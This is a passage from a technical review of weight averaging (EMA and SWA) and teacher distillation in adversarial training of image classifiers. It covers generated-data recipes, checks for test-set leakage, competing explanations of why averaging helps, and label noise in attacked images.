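Averaging alone leaves a 9-point decline, and adding around 500,000 generated images eliminates it. Beyond that, this network gains little from more images unless it also trains for longer. With 20 million images and a larger batch, its final accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the run to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's accuracy, from 54.6% to 53.1%.

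Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adopted the settings of Wang and colleagues and studied how best to divide a given amount of computation between network size and data. They tuned the batch size and learning rate for different amounts of data but kept the decay rate the same. Their best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record.

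They also predict that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%. In a small human study, people did no better than that on the attacked images, because the attack had changed about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. A score of 74% is therefore about 16 points below the likely maximum.

### What the records say about averaging

The table shows the main recipes side by side. Memory is again in epochs of 50,000 images.

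| Recipe | Added data or augmentation | Schedule | τ and batch size | Memory in epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | Staircase | √0.995, 512 | 4.1 | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Real photographs | Cosine | 0.995, 1,024 | 4.1 | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | CutMix | Staircase | 0.999, 512 | 10.2 | 60.07% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated images | Cosine | 0.995, 1,024 | 4.1 | 66.1% |
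| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated images | Cyclic, with cosine decay | 0.995, 1,024 | 4.1 | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated images | Cyclic, with cosine decay | 0.995, 2,048 | 8.2 | 74% |

Wang and colleagues, like Bartoldson and colleagues, give τ = 0.995 for every batch size. The last two memories are based on the assumption that they applied this value at each step without rescaling it. If so, Wang and colleagues' runs with a batch size of 512 had a memory of only 2 epochs, and the length of the average varied across their runs.

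Averaging was used in both the first row and the last, so the rise of about 17 points in robust accuracy between them comes from data, computation and other changes. The main comparisons in the three papers on generated data use averaging throughout and vary the images, network and length of training, so they do not measure averaging's contribution. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results has terms for network size, number of images and image quality, but none for averaging.

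RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by the same AutoAttack test. Research has since turned to other methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal representations of diffusion models as an additional training signal and reports consistent improvements beyond those from generated images.

The learning-rate schedule gives a reason to think that averaging contributes little to the final scores of the generated-data recipes. Gowal and colleagues lower the rate to zero along a cosine curve. When a small fraction s of the run remains, the rate is about

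(π·s / 2)²

of its starting value. Their average has a memory of 200 steps in a run of about 19,500, and 95% of it comes from the last 600 steps, or 3% of the run. At that point the rate has already fallen below 0.25% of its starting value. The raw weights hardly move any more, so their average should be almost identical to the latest weights. With the staircase schedule of Rebuffi and colleagues, by contrast, the final rate is 10% of the starting value, at least forty times as high, and the checkpoints continue to differ.

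By contrast, averaging probably mattered a great deal in the run by Wang and colleagues without generated images. Its best checkpoint came at epoch 91 of 400, when a single cosine decay would still have kept the learning rate at 88% of its starting value, so the raw weights would have been fluctuating strongly. This is an inference from the schedules, and none of these papers tests it directly. A test would only require saving the raw weights alongside the average and comparing the two under AutoAttack.

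### Are the generated images too close to the test images?

Another objection to synthetic data is that some generated images may be nearly copies of test images. The network would then in effect have trained on part of the test set, and its score would be too high.

For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained their generators only on the training images, so the generators had no direct access to the test set. To see which real images the generated ones resembled, they took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generated data, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour using features from a standard image classifier. For their diffusion model, the neighbour was a training image in 29.3% of cases, a test image in 29.2%, and another generated image in the rest. Had the model copied training images, the first figure would have been well above the second. For MixUp,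 which stays close to the images it blends, the neighbour was a training image in 90.3% of cases and a test image in 3.9%.

This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that the generator mostly copies. A good model of the underlying distribution should produce images that lie equally close to both sets. But the check measures which set is closer, not how close the nearest image is, and a sample of 10,000 will probably miss rare near-copies. The largest recipe uses 300 million generated images, or 30,000 for every test image, so even a very low rate of near-copies could affect many test images.

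A cruder experiment shows that some of the benefit does not depend on realistic images. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and sampled extremely blurry images from it. Only 0.2% of these images had a test image as their nearest neighbour, but they raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Near-copies of test images therefore cannot explain this small gain, though they could still explain most of the 6.3 points that the diffusion model's images added.

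The objection is stronger for Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues reached 23.4% with a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet's training images, and 31.3% with one trained on the full ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have learned from some of the test photographs. But it also had far more training data, which could explain the improvement without any leak.

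Removing the generated images closest to the test set and retraining would help to show whether test data leaked into the generated images, as would testing the finished networks on newly collected photographs. A leak would probably raise the scores of both raw and averaged networks, so it would make the published scores less reliable but have less effect on comparisons between the two.

### Settings for three situations

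These settings assume TRADES and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The decay rates are for a batch size of 512 and need to be converted for other batch sizes using the rule of Busbridge and colleagues. The 10-epoch memory for CutMix would need testing before use with extra data. In the 2020 ablation with 500,000 real photographs, an average with a 20-epoch memory did worse than no averaging.

| | Original data only | Original data with CutMix | 500,000 or more generated images |
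|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Staircase | Staircase | Cosine decay to zero |
| Length of run | About 200 epochs | About 400 epochs | 400 epochs or more, as computation allows |
| Memory of the average | 1.4 to 4 epochs | About 10 epochs | 4 to 8 epochs |
| τ at batch size 512 | 0.9925 to 0.9975 | 0.999 | 0.9975 to 0.9988 |
| Augmentation | Random crops and flips | CutMix, applied before the attack | Random crops and flips |
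| Original to generated images in each batch | All original | All original | 3 to 7 with 1 million, 2 to 8 with more |
| Early stopping | Essential | Keep as a safeguard | Makes little difference |
| Gain from averaging over an early-stopped raw network | 0.8 to 1.5 points | About 5 points, inferred from the ensemble result | Not measured separately, probably small |

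## Why averaging helps

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why averaging helps. The average may cancel random movement of the weights, act like an ensemble, lie in a flatter part of the loss, or depend less on individual training images. These explanations lead to different predictions about when averaging should help, and published results conflict with some of those predictions.

### Noise reduction

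The oldest explanation comes from the theory of optimisation. Each weight update uses the gradient from a single batch, which differs at random from the gradient over the whole training set. These errors keep the weights moving even after they reach a minimum. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work through the simplest case, a single weight x with the loss ½dx². The minimum is at 0, and d is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. If η is the learning rate and each gradient contains an independent error ξ with variance σ², one step is

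x ← (1 − ηd)·x − ηξ

The first part pulls the weight towards 0 and the second knocks it away. They balance when the variance of x is

v = ησ² / ( d·(2 − ηd) )

The loss is then dv/2 above its minimum on average. With d = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance v is 0.053, so x is typically 0.23 from the minimum, and longer training does not bring it closer.

Averaging n independent snapshots of x would divide both the variance and the excess loss by n. With 25 snapshots, the typical distance would fall from 0.23 to 0.046 and the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.001.

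Successive snapshots are not independent, however, because each step changes the weight only a little. Their correlation is b = 1 − ηd, or 0.9 in this example. For large n, the variance of the average is about

(v / n) · (1 + b) / (1 − b)

which is 19 times as high as for independent snapshots. A hundred consecutive snapshots therefore reduce the variance only about as much as five or six independent ones.

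For an EMA, Hu, Chen and colleagues derive the exact fraction of the variance that remains:

(1 − τ)(1 + τb) / ( (1 + τ)(1 − τb) )

Let M be the memory of the EMA in steps and K = 1/(ηd) the number of steps the weight takes to forget a disturbance. When both are large, the fraction is close to K/(K + M). These are the exact values for Pan and Yao's setting, τ = 0.9995:

| Correlation b | K (steps) | Variance left in the EMA |
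|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 83% |

The weights of a real network can move in millions of directions with different curvatures. Averaging removes almost all the noise in steep directions, where the weights return quickly, and very little in flat ones. In directions with no curvature at all, the weights follow the random walk discussed with Pan's drift argument.

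Lowering the learning rate also reduces the noise. In the example, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the variance by 10.5, and so does an EMA with a memory of about 90 steps at the original rate. Averaging should therefore help most while the rate is high and stop helping as the rate approaches zero. Experiments have shown both effects. Gowal and colleagues found that their averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, 2024) trained image classifiers without attacks and found that the averaged and raw networks became the same as the rate neared zero.

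The noise should also return quickly if someone copies the average into the raw weights and continues training. In the example, 88% of the variance returns within ten steps. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried this and found no benefit, because the noisy updates soon degraded the copied weights. Methods that copy the average back to slow the weights down, or to undo a collapse, do not rely on the noise staying low.

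### What noise reduction leaves out

In ordinary training, averaging does more than remove noise. Lowering the learning rate almost to zero also removes noise, but the resulting network is less accurate than an averaged one. On CIFAR-100, Morales-Brotons and colleagues measured 77.6% accuracy for a fully trained ResNet-18 and 78.6% for its EMA, stopped at its best epoch. With a WRN-28-10, the figures were 81.1% and 82.7%.

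They suggest that the low learning rate itself does harm. At a high rate, noise in the weight updates keeps the network from fitting quirks of individual images, and an average taken at that stage is already stable enough to use. They tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the training images. The averaged network peaked at 65.2% accuracy while the rate was still high, 9.65 points above the best network without averaging, then dropped to 55.5% by the end. It memorised the wrong labels as the rate fell, and a separate check ruled out longer training as the cause.

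Robust overfitting also tends to begin after the learning rate drops, so averaging may help adversarial training in the same way. That would fit the large gains under gradual schedules. But a high rate does not seem to prevent the decline in robust accuracy entirely. When Stutz and colleagues kept the rate at 0.05 throughout, robust accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 41.1% at the selected checkpoint to 37.1% at the end, though some of that drop may be ordinary fluctuation. With their usual staircase schedule, it fell from 45.4% to 37.2%.

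The network with the least noise is also not always the best. Hu, Chen and colleagues trained an image generator with 675 million parameters and measured how much its weights varied over 20 successive checkpoints. An EMA reduced the variance to 0.08% of the raw network's, lowering the learning rate reduced it to 0.01%, and doing both reduced it to 0.002%. But the averaged network's loss rose slightly over the 5,000 steps after the learning rate was lowered, while it kept falling when the rate was held constant.

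In the same experiment, the EMA still improved the generated images after the learning rate had fallen to 1% of its original value. The average still contained many weights from when the rate was much higher, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that averaging stops helping at low rates. The rate had taken 40,000 steps to fall, and the EMA had a memory of around 10,000 steps. This estimate comes from the EMA's movement, which shrank by about 9.5% every 1,000 steps after the rate stopped falling. In the adversarial recipes with generated images, the memory covers only about 1% of the run.

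Averaging also doesn't change the value that the weights fluctuate around. Hu, Chen and colleagues show this with an asymmetric loss, x²/2 + a(sin x − x), whose minimum is at 0. The noisy weight fluctuates around a positive value instead, and its average settles there too. With a = 0.5 and the same noise as before, that value is only about 0.013. Robust overfitting is a much larger shift of this kind. The weights move towards a region that suits the training images but not the test images, and the average follows them after a delay.

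*A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) notes that classical theory dealt mainly with statistical efficiency, whereas people who train neural networks care more about accuracy on new data. The other explanations are attempts to fill that gap.

### Ensembling

Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA to imitate an ensemble of snapshots from a single training run. An ensemble of k networks needs k times as much computation per prediction, while the averaged network needs no more than an ordinary one. Rebuffi and colleagues likewise describe averaging as a temporal ensemble. A Taylor expansion shows when the averaged network's predictions are close to the ensemble's.

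Let θ̄ be the mean of the snapshots and dᵢ the displacement of snapshot i from it, so the displacements add up to zero. For a given image, attacked or not, the output of snapshot i is approximately

f(θ̄ + dᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + g·dᵢ + ½ · dᵢᵀH dᵢ

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and H, the Hessian, contains its second derivatives. When we average over the snapshots, the terms in g cancel:

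mean of f(θ̄ + dᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ½ · mean of dᵢᵀH dᵢ

The ensemble's output therefore matches that of the averaged network to first order, and the error shrinks with the square of the distance between snapshots. A network that simply multiplies two weights, f = w₁w₂, shows the effect:

| Weights of the two snapshots | Their outputs | Mean of the outputs | Output at the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
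| (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 |
| (1.05, 1.05) and (0.95, 0.95) | 1.1025 and 0.9025 | 1.0025 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the distance halves the difference between the two outputs, from 0.40 to 0.20, but cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.01 to 0.0025. In the last row, averaging the weights of two networks that have the same output gives a network that always returns 0. Separately trained networks can easily be this far apart, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. The match is also poor early in training and just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, because the average then mixes distant weights.

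ReLU causes another problem because its slope jumps at zero. If a unit's input is 0.1 in one snapshot and −0.1 in another, the mean output is 0.05, but the output at the mean input is 0. This error shrinks only in proportion to the distance between snapshots. It matters less in a large network, where few units have inputs this close to zero for any one image.

Even a good first-order match does not guarantee that averaging brings the benefit of an ensemble, because that benefit is itself second-order. Treat the output as a single number, and let ℓ′ and ℓ″ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to it. Compared with the mean loss of the snapshots, the ensemble's loss is lower by about

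½ · ℓ″ · mean of (g·dᵢ)²

and the averaged network's loss is lower by about

½ · ℓ″ · mean of (g·dᵢ)² + ½ · ℓ′ · mean of dᵢᵀH dᵢ

The extra term can add to the benefit or cancel it. It is small when the network already fits the image well, because ℓ′ is then close to zero. It can be large for attacked images that the network misclassifies, which are the images where robust accuracy could improve.

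The second expression is half the curvature of the loss times the variance of the weights, the same quantity as dv/2 in the noise example. So for nearby snapshots, noise reduction and ensembling are largely two descriptions of one effect. The ensembling description adds that the gain depends on the snapshots making different mistakes, as Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix checkpoints did.

Ensembling should also make separate training runs agree more often. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that two raw ResNet-18s trained with different seeds disagreed on 18.8% of CIFAR-100 test images, while two averaged ones disagreed on 11.7%. But they took the averaged networks from the epoch with the lowest validation loss and the raw networks from the end of training, so earlier stopping may explain part of the difference.

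### Flatness

The third explanation is that the average lies near the centre of a wide region of low training loss. Izmailov and colleagues observed that the surfaces of the training loss and the test error have similar shapes but are slightly shifted. A network near the edge of this region may therefore fall outside the region of low test error, while one near the centre probably does not.

Individual snapshots tend to stay near the edge. If the noise is equal in a million independent directions, the squared distance from the centre varies by only about 0.14% between snapshots, so they all lie on a thin shell and their mean lies inside it.

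Izmailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, without attacks, by shifting each network's weights in ten random directions. They had to shift the averaged network's weights much further than the conventionally trained network's to raise the error by the same amount. The averaged network also had slightly higher training loss but 1.5 points lower test error. Noise reduction alone should have lowered both, so this is good evidence that the position of the average matters, at least in ordinary training.

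Chen and colleagues gave the same explanation for adversarial training, and Stutz and colleagues developed a way to measure the flatness of the robust loss. Their average-case measure is

mean over ν of [ robust loss at w + ν ] − robust loss at w

Here w stands for the weights, and ν is a random change whose length in each layer is at most half that of the layer's weights. A low value means the loss is flat. The measurement reruns PGD on the altered network for every ν, using ten random changes per batch and 1,000 test images in total. A worst-case version uses much smaller weight changes and searches for the most harmful ones together with the attack on the images.

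Flatness worsened as soon as robust overfitting began. Across all the trained networks, the average-case flatness measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. The correlation was 0.54 for the worst-case measure and only 0.27 for the average-case flatness of the clean loss.

#### The scaling objection

Laurent Dinh and colleagues had objected in 2017 that flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. For example, a network that computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x), with both weights equal to 1, outputs 1 when x = 1. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output to 1.1 in the original network and to 2 in the rescaled one. Rescaling can therefore make the same function look sharp or flat.

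Stutz and colleagues avoid this by measuring each change relative to the layer's weights. A 10% increase in w₂ raises the output to 1.1 in both versions. They tested this on a trained network by halving and doubling the weights of its convolutional layers, a change that batch normalisation cancels out. The average-case measure was 1.36 for the halved weights, 1.21 for the original and 1.27 for the doubled ones. The largest second derivative of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, was 7,936, 1,990 and 505, in the same order.

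This answers the objection for changes that don't affect the outputs, but a network's confidence can still affect the measure. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the logits without changing any prediction, but it increases the loss on misclassified images and how much the loss changes when the weights move. Confidence can therefore raise both quantities that Stutz and colleagues correlated, which may explain part of the 0.85. Some of their results suggest this. Label smoothing reduced the flatness measure from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. The network trained at a constant learning rate had a flatness measure of 0.44, yet its final robust accuracy was no better than the baseline's.

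#### Flatness of the averaged networks

Stutz and colleagues also measured networks trained with an EMA. These are their results at the end of training, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network | Memory in steps | Robust accuracy | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 37.2% | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| τ = 0.98 | 50 | 39.0% | 1.37 | 5.60 |
| τ = 0.985 | 67 | 37.7% | 1.35 | 6.51 |
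| τ = 0.99 | 100 | 38.6% | 1.44 | 4.98 |
| τ = 0.9975 | 400 | 40.0% | 1.29 | 6.00 |

All four averaged networks were more robust than the baseline, but none was flatter on the average-case measure. This is only weak evidence against the flatness explanation, because the differences are small compared with the noise. Rescaling the baseline's weights moved the average-case measure by up to 0.15, and retraining the baseline changed the worst-case measure from 6.49 to 5.1. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

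The test was also unlikely to show much, because the averaged weights should have been nearly identical to the raw ones by the end of training. The learning rate had fallen to a thousandth of its initial value by then, and the longest average reached back about one epoch. Measuring flatness at the averaged network's best epoch would be more informative.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) looks for flat regions directly by making small random changes to the weights during training. It reports better clean and robust accuracy than Chen and colleagues' method achieves. This suggests that looking for flat regions helps, but it doesn't suggest that averaging works by finding them.

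For small changes to the weights, the average-case measure is half the curvature of the loss times the variance of ν. Replacing ν with the snapshots' displacements gives the formula for the gain from averaging. For a given amount of noise, averaging therefore helps more where the loss is sharper, which may be why it improves robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. In the baseline network of Stutz and colleagues, random changes to the weights raised the robust loss by 1.22 and the clean loss by only 0.21.

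### Stability

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from uniform stability, a concept in learning theory. Suppose two runs make the same random choices and use the same training set except for one image. The training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if the expected loss of the two resulting networks never differs by more than s on any image. A known theorem then guarantees that the expected gap between training and test loss is at most s.

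For ordinary training with a smooth loss, s is of order T^q/n, where T is the number of steps, n the number of training images and q a constant between 0 and 1. For adversarial training, the bound has another term:

T^q · ε + T^q / n

The new term grows with training time and with the attack size ε, and it disappears when there is no attack. More data does not reduce it. This matches the observation that robust accuracy declines late in training while clean accuracy usually does not.

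The term arises because the adversarial loss is not smooth. If an attacker can choose between two perturbations that give losses of 1 + w and 1 − w, it picks the one with the larger loss. The loss is then 1 + |w|, and its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves a run at w = −0.001 to 0.099 and a run at w = 0.001 to −0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. On a smooth loss, two runs this close would receive almost the same update. A jump like this can occur on any image, including those that both training sets share, so adding images does not help.

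#### Adding a pull towards the average

Xiao and colleagues remove the extra term with an algorithm based on the Moreau envelope, a standard tool for handling non-smooth functions. It keeps raw weights w and averaged weights u, and uses the loss

h(w) + (p / 2) · ‖w − u‖²

where h is the adversarial loss and p sets the strength of a pull towards the average. Each round has two parts:

1. Train w for an epoch on this loss, with u fixed.
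2. Update the average, u ← τ·u + (1 − τ)·w.

If p is large enough, the penalty makes the loss in the first part strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point. Replacing one of the n training images then moves that point by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, even if the loss's slope has jumps. The bound for the whole algorithm returns to order T^q/n.

The proof requires p to be larger than a constant l, which measures how far the adversarial loss is from convex. It also assumes that each round of training gets close to the minimum of its objective. Plain averaging is the limit as p goes to 0, where the pull on the raw weights vanishes. In that limit, p is smaller than l for any non-convex loss, so the guarantee no longer holds.

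Xiao and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simple non-smooth problem, estimating the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution from 10 to 100,000 samples. With ordinary gradient descent, the gap between training and test loss did not go to zero as the samples increased. With the pull, it did. They then trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

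| Training loss and data | Ordinary training | With the pull and averaging | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% | 3.32 |
| TRADES with extra data | 59.45% | 62.76% | 3.31 |
| PGD training | 50.80% | 51.66% | 0.86 |
| PGD training with extra data | 58.41% | 59.14% | 0.73 |

For each loss, the gain is about the same with and without extra data, as expected if the algorithm and the data reduce separate terms. But the figures for ordinary training come from Gowal and colleagues, so differences in code and settings may explain part of the gain. In their experiments with PGD training, plain averaging at its best decay rate did at least as well, with and without extra data, so the pull has no visible benefit there.

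Xiao and colleagues' own test of p supports the same conclusion. With TRADES and p = 0, which is plain averaging, robust accuracy was 63.17%. For values of p from 0.00001 to 10, it ranged from 62.69% to 63.86%, with no trend. They also list results for p up to 100,000, but those runs cannot have used the formula as printed. With p = 100,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step would multiply the distance from u by 1 − ηp, or about −10,000, so the weights would have diverged at once. Raising the decay rate τ from 0 to 0.995 had a much larger effect than changing p, increasing robust accuracy from 56.86% to 63.17%.

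Extra data should leave the ε term unchanged, yet when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images, their raw network did not overfit. This suggests that the ε term is not the main cause of the decline in practice, though it does not contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the gap.

### Separating the explanations

The table compares the explanations with results from this and earlier sections.

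| Observation | Noise reduction | Ensembling | Flatness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears as the learning rate nears zero | Explains it | Explains it, since the snapshots become identical | Does not explain it alone | Does not explain it |
| In ordinary training, the average beats a fully trained raw network | Only if the low learning rate does harm | Explains it | Explains it | Does not explain it, since there is no attack |
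| Averaging helps even when the raw network does not overfit | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it | Allows a gain, but not the raw network's lack of overfitting |
| The averaged network eventually overfits | Explains it, since the centre moves | Explains it, since every member overfits | Only if the average also becomes sharp | Allows it, since plain averaging has no guarantee |
| Plain averaging does as well as averaging with a pull | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it | Conflicts with it |

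Noise reduction accounts for most of the benefit of averaging, particularly if a low learning rate also encourages overfitting. Ensembling and flatness are harder to rule out because their predictions overlap with those of noise reduction.

One adversarial training run could separate these three. It would save about 20 snapshots while the learning rate is still high and robust test accuracy has not begun to fall. From these, a researcher could build three classifiers:

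- a single network with the mean of the 20 sets of weights
- an ensemble that averages the outputs of the 20 networks, attacked as a whole
- a raw network that starts from the last snapshot and trains for a few more epochs while the learning rate falls to nearly zero

If only noise matters, the averaged network and the further-trained raw network should have similar robust accuracy on training and test images. If ensembling matters, the averaged network should make nearly the same mistakes as the ensemble, and both should beat the raw network. If flatness matters, the averaged network should beat the raw one on test images but not training images, and should also measure flatter when both have the same average confidence.

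Testing stability requires a separate experiment that trains several seeds to the end with p = 0 and with p = 1, using the same averaging rule and no early stopping. If the missing guarantee matters in practice, robust accuracy should decline only in the runs without the pull.

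## Distilling from a teacher trained beforehand

Averaging doesn't stop the raw network from overfitting, and eventually the averaged weights overfit too. Distillation acts earlier, by changing the labels that the raw network learns from. Chen and colleagues combine the two methods by training two teachers, then training a student on the teachers' soft labels while SWA averages the student's weights.

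### The procedure

All three networks have the same architecture, a ResNet-18 in the public commands of Chen and colleagues. The steps are:

1. Train a network on clean images and keep the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy. This is the standard teacher.
2. Train another network with PGD and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. This is the robust teacher.
3. Train the student on attacked images, using the true labels and the soft labels of both teachers.
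4. From the first drop in the learning rate, average the student's weights with SWA, and test the averaged network.

As AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes it, the student's loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

w₀ · L( f(x′), y ) + w₁ · D( f(x′), r ) + w₂ · D( f(x′), s )

Here x′ is the attacked image, L is the cross-entropy with the true label y, and D is a distillation loss. The soft labels r and s come from the robust and standard teachers, respectively.

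*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) gives the recommended settings as a temperature of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for the robust teacher. In their reproduction, Dong, Liu and Shang gave the standard teacher a weight of 0.2. The public commands specify only the two teacher files and leave the weights and temperature at the code's defaults, so anyone reproducing the method should record those defaults.

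This procedure still involves early stopping, because someone has to choose the robust teacher's checkpoint. That choice matters, since *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links overconfident soft labels to robust overfitting in the student.

A standard teacher and a robust teacher have opposite effects on clean accuracy and robustness. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a teacher and with each teacher separately. Without a teacher, it reached 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.0% under AutoAttack. With a standard teacher, it reached 86.3% and 44.6%, and with a robust teacher, 82.7% and 47.7%. Using both teachers can raise clean accuracy somewhat without giving up the gain in robustness.

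### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. These ranges cover two ways of limiting the perturbation and three training methods (PGD, TRADES and FGSM).

Dong and colleagues trained the full method and a version with only the robust teacher, in the same code. They used a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 80 and 120. The robust accuracies are under AutoAttack:

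| Training | Robust, best and last | Gap (points) | Clean, best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.35%, 41.42% | 5.93 | 82.67%, 84.91% |
| Robust teacher only | 48.76%, 46.33% | 2.43 | 82.89%, 85.49% |
| Both teachers and SWA | 49.98%, 49.89% | 0.09 | 85.06%, 85.52% |

At the best checkpoint, the full method gains 2.6 points of robust accuracy and 2.4 points of clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report a lower range for the robust gain and a higher range for the clean gain, so their ranges don't reliably predict the gains in a new setup.

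The table has no row for SWA alone. The closest substitute is the SWA result for a similar network in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*. Putting the two studies together gives these approximate gains over plain PGD training:

| Part | Gain at the best checkpoint | Gain at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 1.4 points | 4.9 points |
| SWA only | 0.9 points | 6.1 points |
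| Both teachers and SWA | 2.6 points | 8.5 points |

At the best checkpoint, the separate gains from distillation and averaging nearly add up to the gain from combining them. At the last checkpoint, they add up to 11.0 points, more than the full method's 8.5, because distillation and averaging partly remove the same decline. Someone who already stops early therefore has more reason to combine them than the last-checkpoint figures suggest. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different code and only the full method includes a standard teacher.

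### Checks for gradient masking

Soft labels make a network less confident, which can weaken the gradients an attack relies on, an effect called gradient masking. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their networks with transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a different network and then give the perturbed image to the one under test. If the tested network resisted PGD only because its own gradients were uninformative, images made with another network's gradients could still fool it. Chen and colleagues concluded that gradient masking did not explain their results.

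A transfer attack is usually weaker than a direct one, so passing this test is only modest evidence. Dong and colleagues tested distillation from a robust teacher more stringently, using settings tuned by a method described below. At the best checkpoint, distillation gained 1.4 points under PGD with 1,000 steps, 1.7 under AutoAttack, 1.8 under Square and 2.0 under RayS. Square and RayS do not use gradients, so gradient masking would not protect a network against them. The similar gains under all four attacks suggest the improvement is real.

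Chen and colleagues also plotted the loss surface and found that their method flattened it. Their code page labels the plot as the input space, so it shows how the loss changes with the image, whereas the flatness measures of Stutz and colleagues concern changes to the weights. A flat loss around an image is close to what robustness means, so the plot confirms the effect more than it explains it. Masked gradients can also make the loss look flat, which is another reason the attack results matter more.

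AI-Scholar also describes a comparison using t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional features onto two dimensions. Images of different classes, including attacked images, separated more clearly with distillation than with label smoothing. Distances in such maps depend heavily on the settings, and clear separation does not measure robust accuracy.

### Attacked images with the wrong label

Dong and colleagues argue that soft labels help because hard labels are partly wrong for attacked images. An attack that makes a photograph of a cat look slightly more like a dog changes the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each class, but the training label stays at 100% cat. They call this mismatch label noise.

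They measure it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose every attacked image has a true probability of 90% for its original class, with the other 10% spread over the remaining classes. The distance from the hard label is then 10%. If someone drew a label for each image from its true probabilities, a tenth of the labels would differ from the ones used in training. So even a slight change to each image makes the training set as noisy as one with a tenth of its labels wrong.

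For an attack on an ideal classifier, Dong and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε / 2) · (1 − q) · (σ / L) − (ε² / 4) · σ′

Here ε is the limit on the attack's size, and q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. L limits how fast the true probability can change with the image, and σ and σ′ are that probability's smallest and largest curvatures. For small ε, the bound grows with the size of the attack and with the ambiguity of the images. Nobody can measure these constants for real photographs, and the bound gives no information when the expression is negative. The bound shows how label noise could arise but not how much there is on CIFAR-10. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the original label no longer fitted about a tenth of the attacked images, which is more direct evidence that some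 label noise exists.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether attacked images cause overfitting outside adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once each using a robust network, then trained another network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With an attack limit of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the original images, or on images with random Gaussian noise of up to 80/255, which raised the test error to a similar level.

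Label noise would produce this result, but the experiment does not distinguish it from another possible explanation. The attack uses the true label to compute each perturbation, whereas random noise does not depend on the label. The perturbations could therefore reveal the labels, and a network might learn to recognise the perturbations instead of the objects.

Other results fit the label noise explanation better. Robust overfitting disappeared when Dong and colleagues limited attacks to small perturbations, or used only images that an ensemble classified confidently. When a relatively large Wide ResNet (WRN-28-5) was trained for a very long time at a fixed learning rate, its robust test error rose and eventually fell again. This pattern is called double descent, and in ordinary training researchers have seen it mainly when many labels are wrong. The timing of robust overfitting also matches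 the experiment of Morales-Brotons and colleagues on mislabelled images, where the network memorised the wrong labels as the learning rate fell.

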